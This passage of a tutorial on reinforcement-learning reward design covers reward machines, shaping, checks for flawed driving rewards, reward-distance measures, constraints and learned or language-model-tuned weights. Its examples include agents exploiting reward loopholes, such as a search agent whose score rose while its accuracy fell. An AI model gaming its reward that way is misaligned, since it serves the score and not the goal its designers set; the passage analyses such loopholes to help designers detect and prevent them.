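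The maze controller in TAG does this. It receives 0.02 the first time the marble reaches each checkpoint in an episode, and nothing for later visits. In the three-state example, suppose the agent receives 8 on first reaching the boundary and 2 on first reaching the goal, with no reward for staying in either. An agent that stops at the boundary gets a return of 8, and one that continues to the goal gets 8 + 0.99 × 2 = 9.98. The agent can no longer accumulate reward by staying at the boundary, but a one-time bonus, unlike a potential, can still make a detour worthwhile.

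A reward machine is a general way to write such rules. It consists of a finite set of stages, rules for which events move the agent from one stage to another, and a reward for each combination of stage and event. For a delivery robot, the stages might be "no coffee", "has coffee" and "delivered". Picking up coffee earns a reward only in the first stage, so repeating it earns nothing more. This works only if every event that returns the machine to an earlier stage carries a penalty. If dropping the coffee led back to "no coffee" without a penalty, the agent could drop it and pick it up again for another bonus.

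The agent also has to observe the stage. Otherwise the same visible state sometimes has a reward and sometimes does not, and the agent cannot detect why. Once the stage is part of the state, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again. A threshold with hysteresis switches on at one value and off at another. If it sets a reward weight, the weight depends on the past, so the state must also include whether the switch is on or off. Gillen and colleagues used hysteresis to stop their controller from switching rapidly near the boundary.

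In Ajeleye and colleagues' physics-informed reward machines, each stage has a differential equation for physical quantities such as temperature or elapsed time, and the reward can depend on their values. In the paper's coffee task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee that is still warm enough.

They use the machine to speed up learning in two ways. First, after each real step, the algorithm calculates what the reward and next stage would have been if the agent had been in other stages or at other temperatures, and learns from those cases too. This needs no extra interaction because the rules are known. The second method is potential-based shaping, with a potential over the machine's states computed by solving the machine as a small planning problem.

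Ajeleye and colleagues' shaping formula has the opposite sign from the usual one, adding Φ(current) and subtracting γΦ(next). This does not affect the guarantee, since −Φ is also a potential, but it steers the agent toward states with lower Φ instead of higher. If γ = 0.9 and a stage's computed value of 0.81 were used as Φ, the agent would receive a reward of 0.081 for each step it waited there. Ajeleye and colleagues note that Φ has to be negative in their formula, which turns this reward into a penalty of 0.081.

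They tested the method on the office grid with coffee, a pair of water tanks, the heating of five rooms and a small road network. In the office, it reached the maximum reward in under 5,000 training steps. They compare this with about 20,000 steps for the fastest method in earlier work on reward machines without physics. The figures come from separate experiments, so the physics may not explain the whole difference. At the published cooling rate, coffee that starts at 98 °C also loses only about 0.2 °C over eight one-second steps, so cooling could affect a short delivery only if the required temperature were very close to 98 °C.

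The savings in training steps required much more computation:

| Task | Plain learner | With extra cases and shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.6 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Water tanks | 4.2 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Room heating | 2.2 minutes | 123 minutes |
| Road network | 0.3 minutes | 131 minutes |

This can be a good exchange when each training step wears out a real machine, but less so when simulation is cheap.

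Combining machines brings back the problem of weights. Ajeleye and colleagues averaged the rewards from two machines for an agent with two tasks. They found that averaging could dilute each task's signal and give conflicting feedback, especially when each machine had its own shaping, and performance suffered. If the shaping had used exact potentials over the full combined state, the conflict could have slowed learning but not changed the best policy for the averaged task reward.

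The method also assumes that the agent detects every event correctly. A false detection could move the machine to a later stage and give the agent an unearned reward. TAG's maze controller guards against a similar error, in which its camera tracking sometimes shows the marble jumping to a distant part of the maze. The software counts progress immediately if the marble could have rolled that far in the time. It counts a larger jump only after the new position has persisted over several frames, so a single bad image adds no progress but real fast movement still counts.

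## Testing a reward and replacing the weighted sum

Designers can find many faults in a reward before training by adding up what a few possible behaviours would earn. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) turned this and related ideas into eight checks, which they applied to published rewards for self-driving cars.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
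|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving, not an outcome, with no guarantee such as the potential-based form |
| 2. Preference order | Two behaviours that people clearly rank one way and the returns rank the other way |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The chance of failure at which trying and not trying have equal returns |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that raises the return |
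| 5. Missing terms | Outcomes that matter but have no effect on the reward |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights that someone adjusted until an agent behaved well |
| 8. Incomplete description | No statement of the full reward, discount factor, step length or ending conditions |

Failing any of the first five checks points to a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

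Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers and found clear shaping terms in 13, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. The lane-change penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. They collected the complete reward and task details for ten of the papers, but had to ask the authors for missing information in nine cases. Eight of the ten used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping terms from the task reward or discussed whether the optimal policy stayed the same. Eight teams described how they had chosen their rewards, and all had used trial and error.

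### Crashing, waiting and arriving

The second check compares the returns of two imagined drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed this comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. For example, the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gives 1 for each metre of progress. On a 1 km route, the return is about 501 for the crash and 0 for the parked car.

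The two rewards that passed still needed the third check. One, for crossing a road junction, subtracts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assumed that a safe crossing takes 4 seconds and that waiting lasts until the 20-second time limit, and they did not discount rewards.

| Behaviour | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
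| Crash halfway | 10 | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |
| Wait | 100 | −1 |
| Cross safely | 20 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |

If a policy crosses safely with probability p and otherwise crashes, its expected return equals that of waiting when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. A policy that crashes in 16% of its crossings therefore has a higher return than a car that stays where it is. To make waiting better than a policy that crashes once in 10,000 crossings, the collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10.

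The tolerated crash rate also depends on the time limit. The same task allowed 60 seconds where the view was blocked, so waiting returns −3. If the other two returns stay the same, the tolerated crash rate rises to 35%. A designer who lengthens the time limit this much to help the agent explore could easily miss that the change also doubles the tolerated crash rate.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply. The figures also depend on assumed route lengths, but a tenfold error in those lengths would be too small to explain a 2,000-fold gap.

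One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would teach an unskilled agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a policy that can already drive. If the penalty is raised gradually, its final value defines the goal and the earlier values only help the agent learn.

The same arithmetic applies to an effort penalty. In the earlier swing-up example with λ = 0.1, the return is 11.2 for success and 0 for hanging still. If a failed attempt uses as much torque but never reaches the top, its return is −25.4, so trying is better than hanging still only if the chance of success is at least 69%. Early in training, an agent's chance is well below that, so it may learn to hang still even though the optimal policy is to swing up.

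A second survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found similar weaknesses in how driving rewards combine their terms. Most of the rewards it reviewed add the terms, which gives safety no priority over progress or comfort. Others use hand-tuned weights or switch between rewards according to the state. Many penalise every collision equally, whether the car bumps a post or hits a pedestrian at speed. None of the rewards adapts to context, such as weather or road type.

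The review found no framework for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, which it criticises for relying on manual work. It argues that looking for loopholes by hand is impractical in a task as complex as driving, and proposes generating dangerous traffic situations automatically. This criticism is fair for the fourth check but applies less to the second, which found faults in seven of nine rewards by calculating two sums for each.

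### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who has a plain task reward and a denser version of it can also compare the two directly. A useful measure first has to remove any differences introduced by a potential. A potential can change the reward by 1,000 at every step without changing the optimal policy, so subtracting one reward from the other would be misleading.

EPIC, introduced by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, does this without knowing how the machine moves. For each reward R, let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a random action to a random next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. EPIC replaces the reward for each transition from s to s′ with

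R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

If R contains a potential-based term, the added averages cancel it exactly. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 when the adjusted rewards differ only in scale and 1 when they are exact opposites.

Two rewards that differ only by a constant added to every step also count as the same. Such a constant matters in tasks that can end early, so the designer has to represent the end of an episode as a separate state with a reward of 0.

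A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit grows with 1/(1 − γ). It also grows if the sample contains few of the transitions that good policies use. For a pendulum, a sample of random states with hardly any near upright would be a poor test of a reward for balancing.

STARC, described by Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2024) in a paper of that name, is a family of measures that use the machine's actual dynamics. The earlier corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 2 at the goal, shows one of them at work. First choose any fixed policy as a reference, such as always walking forward. For each reward, calculate the reference policy's value V in every state and replace each step's reward r with

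r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

A potential Φ lowers V by exactly Φ, so Φ cancels. Every forward step now has a reward of 0. If the agent can't step back from position 0, only two numbers remain, one for position 1 and one for position 2. Each is what the agent gains or loses by stepping back once from that position and then walking to the goal. Dividing the pair by its length as a vector removes differences of scale. The distance between two rewards is then the Euclidean distance between their pairs, which ranges from 0 to 2.

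| Added to the task reward | Step back from 1 | Step back from 2 | Distance | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any potential-based term | −0.342 | −0.380 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward bonus of 0.1 | −0.288 | −0.309 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| Forward bonus of 0.5 | −0.073 | −0.025 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| Forward bonus of 1 | 0.197 | 0.330 | 1.99 | 4.82 |

The last column gives an upper bound on how much of the original return an agent can lose by following the optimal policy for the altered reward. In this corridor, the bound is 2.42 times the distance. For a bonus of 0.1, it is much tighter than the general bound ε/(1 − γ), which allows a loss of 1. For a bonus of 1, it exceeds the 1.62 at stake and so guarantees nothing, and this is the bonus that stops the agent from reaching the goal.

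At a bonus of 0.5 the actual loss is zero, because walking straight to the goal is still optimal. The distance is large because shuttling forever between positions 1 and 2 now has a return only 0.11 below the best, compared with 1.62 below it under the task reward alone. The reward therefore does little to steer an imperfect learner away from shuttling. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a large distance means the two rewards differ greatly in how they compare some pair of policies, though the pair need not include the best one.

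Both measures compare one reward with another, so they can show that a dense reward diverges from the task reward, but not that the task reward is right.

### Tests after training

A trained agent that behaves badly may be optimising a bad reward or failing to optimise a good one. Researchers often don't report enough to tell which. Of the eight driving papers that used reward shaping and that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, only three reported the return. The others reported metrics such as the success rate, which don't measure how well the agent did on its own reward.

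A useful report gives the training return, each term separately in its own unit, and a task measure that the agent was not trained on. For a pendulum, these could be the return, the squared torque, the squared angle and the share of time spent upright. Verma noticed the fault in the search agent's reward only because the training score rose while accuracy, measured separately, fell.

Knox and colleagues also describe a way to test a suspected loophole. The designer takes a recorded run, edits it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the fault. If the edited run does, the learner has failed to find behaviour that earns more. In the earlier example with a reward switch at 30°, swinging just short of the boundary earns more than balancing, so more training would not help.

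Varying the weights takes more compute because each setting needs its own training runs. Halving and doubling each weight in turn, with several runs per setting, shows where the behaviour changes suddenly. A weight close to such a change is a poor choice, since a small difference in motor friction or step length could change which behaviour is optimal.

Thresholds are worth checking separately, unless they lie inside a potential, where they can't change the optimal behaviour. The designer can start the machine just inside and just outside the boundary at several speeds and plot the reward along each path. The designer can also count how often the trained machine visits each angle. A cluster just outside the boundary suggests that the agent is avoiding the reward terms that apply inside it.

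### Prices and limits instead of weights

A designer can try to avoid choosing weights by expressing every outcome in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, so that the terms can be added directly. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million in 2020. For a robot, electricity has a price per joule and a worn gearbox has a repair cost. The designer still has to find a price for everything else that matters, including a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. The result is also still a sum, so maximizing it can't select compromises that lie where the trade-off curve bends inward.

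A constraint replaces the weight with a limit. The agent maximises the task return while keeping some other quantity, such as expected squared torque, at or below a limit d. The usual method gives the agent the reward

task reward − λ × squared torque

and adjusts λ, now called a multiplier, during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured squared torque − d))

Here η is a small step size. The weight λ rises when the agent uses more torque than the limit and falls, eventually to zero, when it uses less. At any moment the agent is optimising an ordinary weighted sum, and the method searches for the weight at which the limit holds.

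In the swing-up example, suppose the agent can only swing up at full torque, with a task return of 36.6 and a discounted squared torque of 253.6, or hang still, with 0 for both. If the limit on discounted squared torque is 300, swinging up is allowed and λ falls to 0. If the limit is 200 and η = 0.0001, λ rises by about 0.005 after every update in which the agent swings up and falls by 0.02 after every update in which it hangs still. λ ends up fluctuating around 0.144, the weight at which the two behaviours have equal returns. The agent then swings up 79% of the time, which brings its average discounted squared torque to the limit, although neither behaviour alone would do so.

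A real pendulum can be swung up in gentler ways, so a single policy might settle at the limit. But when the best compromise is a mixture of policies, λ has to keep changing while the agent operates, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues.

Limits are easier to set than weights. An engineer usually knows how much torque a gearbox can withstand, but not how much squared torque to trade for one more step upright. If the software changes units, the engineer converts the limit and the search finds a new λ.

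Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value Constrained Model-Free Continuous Control*, made task performance the constraint and control effort the objective, so the agent minimised effort while meeting a minimum level of performance. They used this for energy-efficient walking with a simulated four-legged robot and for reaching with a real arm. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained controllers for several legged robots and tested them in simulation and on hardware. They wrote many of the usual penalty terms as constraints, which left only one reward coefficient to tune. Their optimiser did not use multipliers, so the result supports constraints in general but not the update rule above.

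The designer still has to choose the limits and say what they apply to. A limit on the expected total allows some runs to exceed it, and a limit on total torque does not prevent a brief peak that strips a gear. The agent can also break any of these limits while it is learning. An unrealistic limit changes the task. If standing adds 90 units per second to a walking robot's torque total, the robot can meet a limit of 80 units per second only by lying down.

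### Safety before comfort

Some goals can be ranked by importance, but there is no natural rate for trading one against another. For a car, avoiding collisions comes first, and a smooth ride matters only after that. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) built such an order into a driving agent, running from safety (no collisions and no leaving the road) through risk, lane keeping and progress to comfort.

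The agent chooses among a fixed set of target speeds and sideways positions. For each objective, it estimates the whole distribution of future returns for every action, not just the average. It scores an action by how close its distribution is to an ideal one, which takes the best available return at each quantile. If one action beats another on safety by more than a tolerance ε, the agent rejects the worse one regardless of the other objectives. If the difference is smaller, it compares the two on risk, then on lane keeping, and so on. It picks at random among the actions that remain.

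The tolerance is necessary because estimates are noisy and because, under a strict order, even a tiny gain in clearance would outweigh any amount of progress, so the car might never move.

The researchers trained each version three times and tested it at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The main comparison was an agent that learned from one weighted sum of the same terms.

| Traffic density | Success: weighted sum | Success: order, ε = 0.2 | Success: order, ε = 0.4 | Collisions: weighted sum | Collisions: order, ε = 0.2 |
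|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 76.3% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 58.0% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 45.5% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

With the tighter tolerance, success rose by about 8 to 20 percentage points. With the looser one, most of that gain disappeared, and in the densest traffic the agent did worse than a second weighted-sum baseline with several networks (49.8%). The choice of tolerance therefore has some of the influence that the choice of weights had. Abouelazm and colleagues tested only one set of weights, so a better-tuned sum might have closed part of the gap.

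They credit part of the success to enforcing the order during training as well as when choosing actions. Doing both raised success in denser traffic by 2.5 to 3.3 points. But enforcing the order only when choosing actions led to fewer collisions at every density, for example 13.6% instead of 17.5% in the lightest traffic. The differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but the extra collisions are awkward for a method whose first priority is safety. Even the best of these agents crashed far too often to be used on a real road.

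The designer has to supply the terms, their order and a tolerance for each. The 2024 review recommended priority rules called rulebooks partly because they need no thresholds, but a threshold seems hard to avoid once an agent compares learned estimates of future returns. Choosing action by action can also produce a worse policy overall, as in the earlier example with two successive decisions.

### Weights learned from demonstrations

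People who can't state a weight may be able to demonstrate what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain their demonstrations, usually a weighted sum of features listed in advance. It tends to give a feature a low weight when people treat it inconsistently, as if they didn't care about it. If someone guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance, the learned weight on distance to the laptop will be low. But the person may have varied the distance only because they were concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

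*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that asks about such features. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either care about the feature or ignore it. If the variation resembles that of the demonstrators who ignore it, the robot tells the user which feature it is unsure about and requests more demonstrations. When fitting the weights, it uses the new demonstrations mainly for that feature and the old ones for the rest.

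Twelve people tested the idea with a real robot arm. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, and after the robot had named the neglected feature. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by an average of 0.021 when the robot named the feature, and worsened by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions. Extra demonstrations therefore helped on average only when people knew what to attend to, even though all of them had been reminded of all four goals beforehand.

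The effect is small, and the study tested only the value of the explanation, because Merker and colleagues made sure the robot always named the right feature. The evidence that the robot can find that feature itself comes from simulation.

The designer still supplies the list of features. If nobody lists the distance to the laptop, no number of demonstrations can give it a weight. The learned reward is also still a weighted sum, with the same limits as a hand-tuned one. Knox and colleagues point out that they see no obvious way to verify a learned reward without already knowing the right one, but that nearly all of their checks still work on it. For example, a designer can still compare the returns of a crash and a parked car.

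### Weights adjusted by a language model

In *SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model does the tuning under restrictions. It first writes a program that splits a task, such as opening a drawer, into stages with conditions like "gripper aligned with the handle". A conventional controller then tries to carry out the program in simulation. A separate check, fixed before the program is written, tests whether the drawer is open. The system accepts the program only if at least one attempt succeeds and no attempt ends with the program reporting success while the drawer is still shut.

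The stages and conditions stay fixed from then on. During reinforcement learning, the language model may change only the relative weights of the conditions within a stage and how much the learned policy can correct an earlier policy trained by imitation. The rest of the reward also limits the damage from poor weights. The agent earns progress reward only when it beats its best score in the current stage, so it can't collect the same reward twice by moving back and forth.

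Across nine tasks, the full system succeeded in 82% of attempts. Eureka, a method in which a language model rewrites the whole reward function in each round, succeeded in 13% with the same language model. That gap does not measure the benefit of restricted weight tuning, since the full system also learned from the controller's successful attempts. When Wang and colleagues kept the reward but removed the controller's attempts from training, success fell to 0%. When they kept those attempts but used only sparse rewards, it was 36%. Both parts evidently matter, but no experiment varied only who chose the weights.

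In the failed runs, some conditions dominated the weighted sum even though each had a bounded cost. The agents met the orientation requirements but drifted away from the target position, and then stopped exploring.

Someone still has to provide the building blocks for the conditions and the sizes of the main rewards and penalties, including a penalty on squared actions. The independent success check matters most, because if it is wrong, the language model will tune the weights towards the wrong result.

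### Physics in the training loss

A designer can also leave the reward alone and put the physics into the rule that updates the policy. Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, do this with the robot's equation of motion,

M(q)q̈ + b = τ

where q stands for the joint positions, q̈ for their accelerations, M(q) for the robot's inertia, b for gravity and the other forces that don't depend on acceleration, and τ for the motor torques. A neural network predicts the acceleration that an action a, which is a set of torques, will produce. The residual is the mismatch

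r = M(q) × (predicted acceleration) + b − a

and the policy maximises its usual objective minus λ_phys times the average squared residual.

The reward stays the same, but the policy now maximises a different objective, so the learned behaviour can change. A simulated robot's motion satisfies its equation of motion whatever torque the policy picks, so if the network predicts perfectly, the residual is zero for every action and the penalty has no effect. Otherwise, the penalty steers the policy towards actions whose results the network predicts well.

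For the 1 kg pendulum with a 1 m rod, M is 1. If the network underestimates the effect of the torque u by 10%, the residual is −0.1u and the penalty is 0.01 × λ_phys × u². This has the same form as an effort penalty, but it is unintended and shrinks if the network improves. Unlike a penalty in the reward, it affects only the current action and does not enter the estimates of future return.

The paper describes the term as discouraging physically impossible actions, but this calculation suggests it measures prediction error instead. The printed update formula also leaves out the action's direct effect on the residual, the "− a" in the definition. If the software follows that formula, the same 10% error pushes the torque up instead of down.

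For reaching tasks, the loss also includes the squared distance between the robot's hand and its target. This term encourages precision rather than enforcing a law of motion. Moving the term from the reward to the loss means the theorem on potentials no longer applies to it, but the term can still change which behaviour training favours.

Chandra and colleagues report up to 79.5% better precision, and success rates more than 7% higher in a task where the robot slides an object to a target. These gains are possible even if the optimum has changed, because a small bias towards predictable actions may help a learner that would otherwise stop far from the best policy. A designer who wants to optimise the final policy for the reward alone could reduce λ_phys to zero before training ends.

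The method needs an accurate model of the robot, which the simulator supplies, and for tasks with contact it also needs friction and impact forces. The designer still has to set the trade-off between physics and task, now by choosing λ_phys and the weights of any extra terms in the loss.
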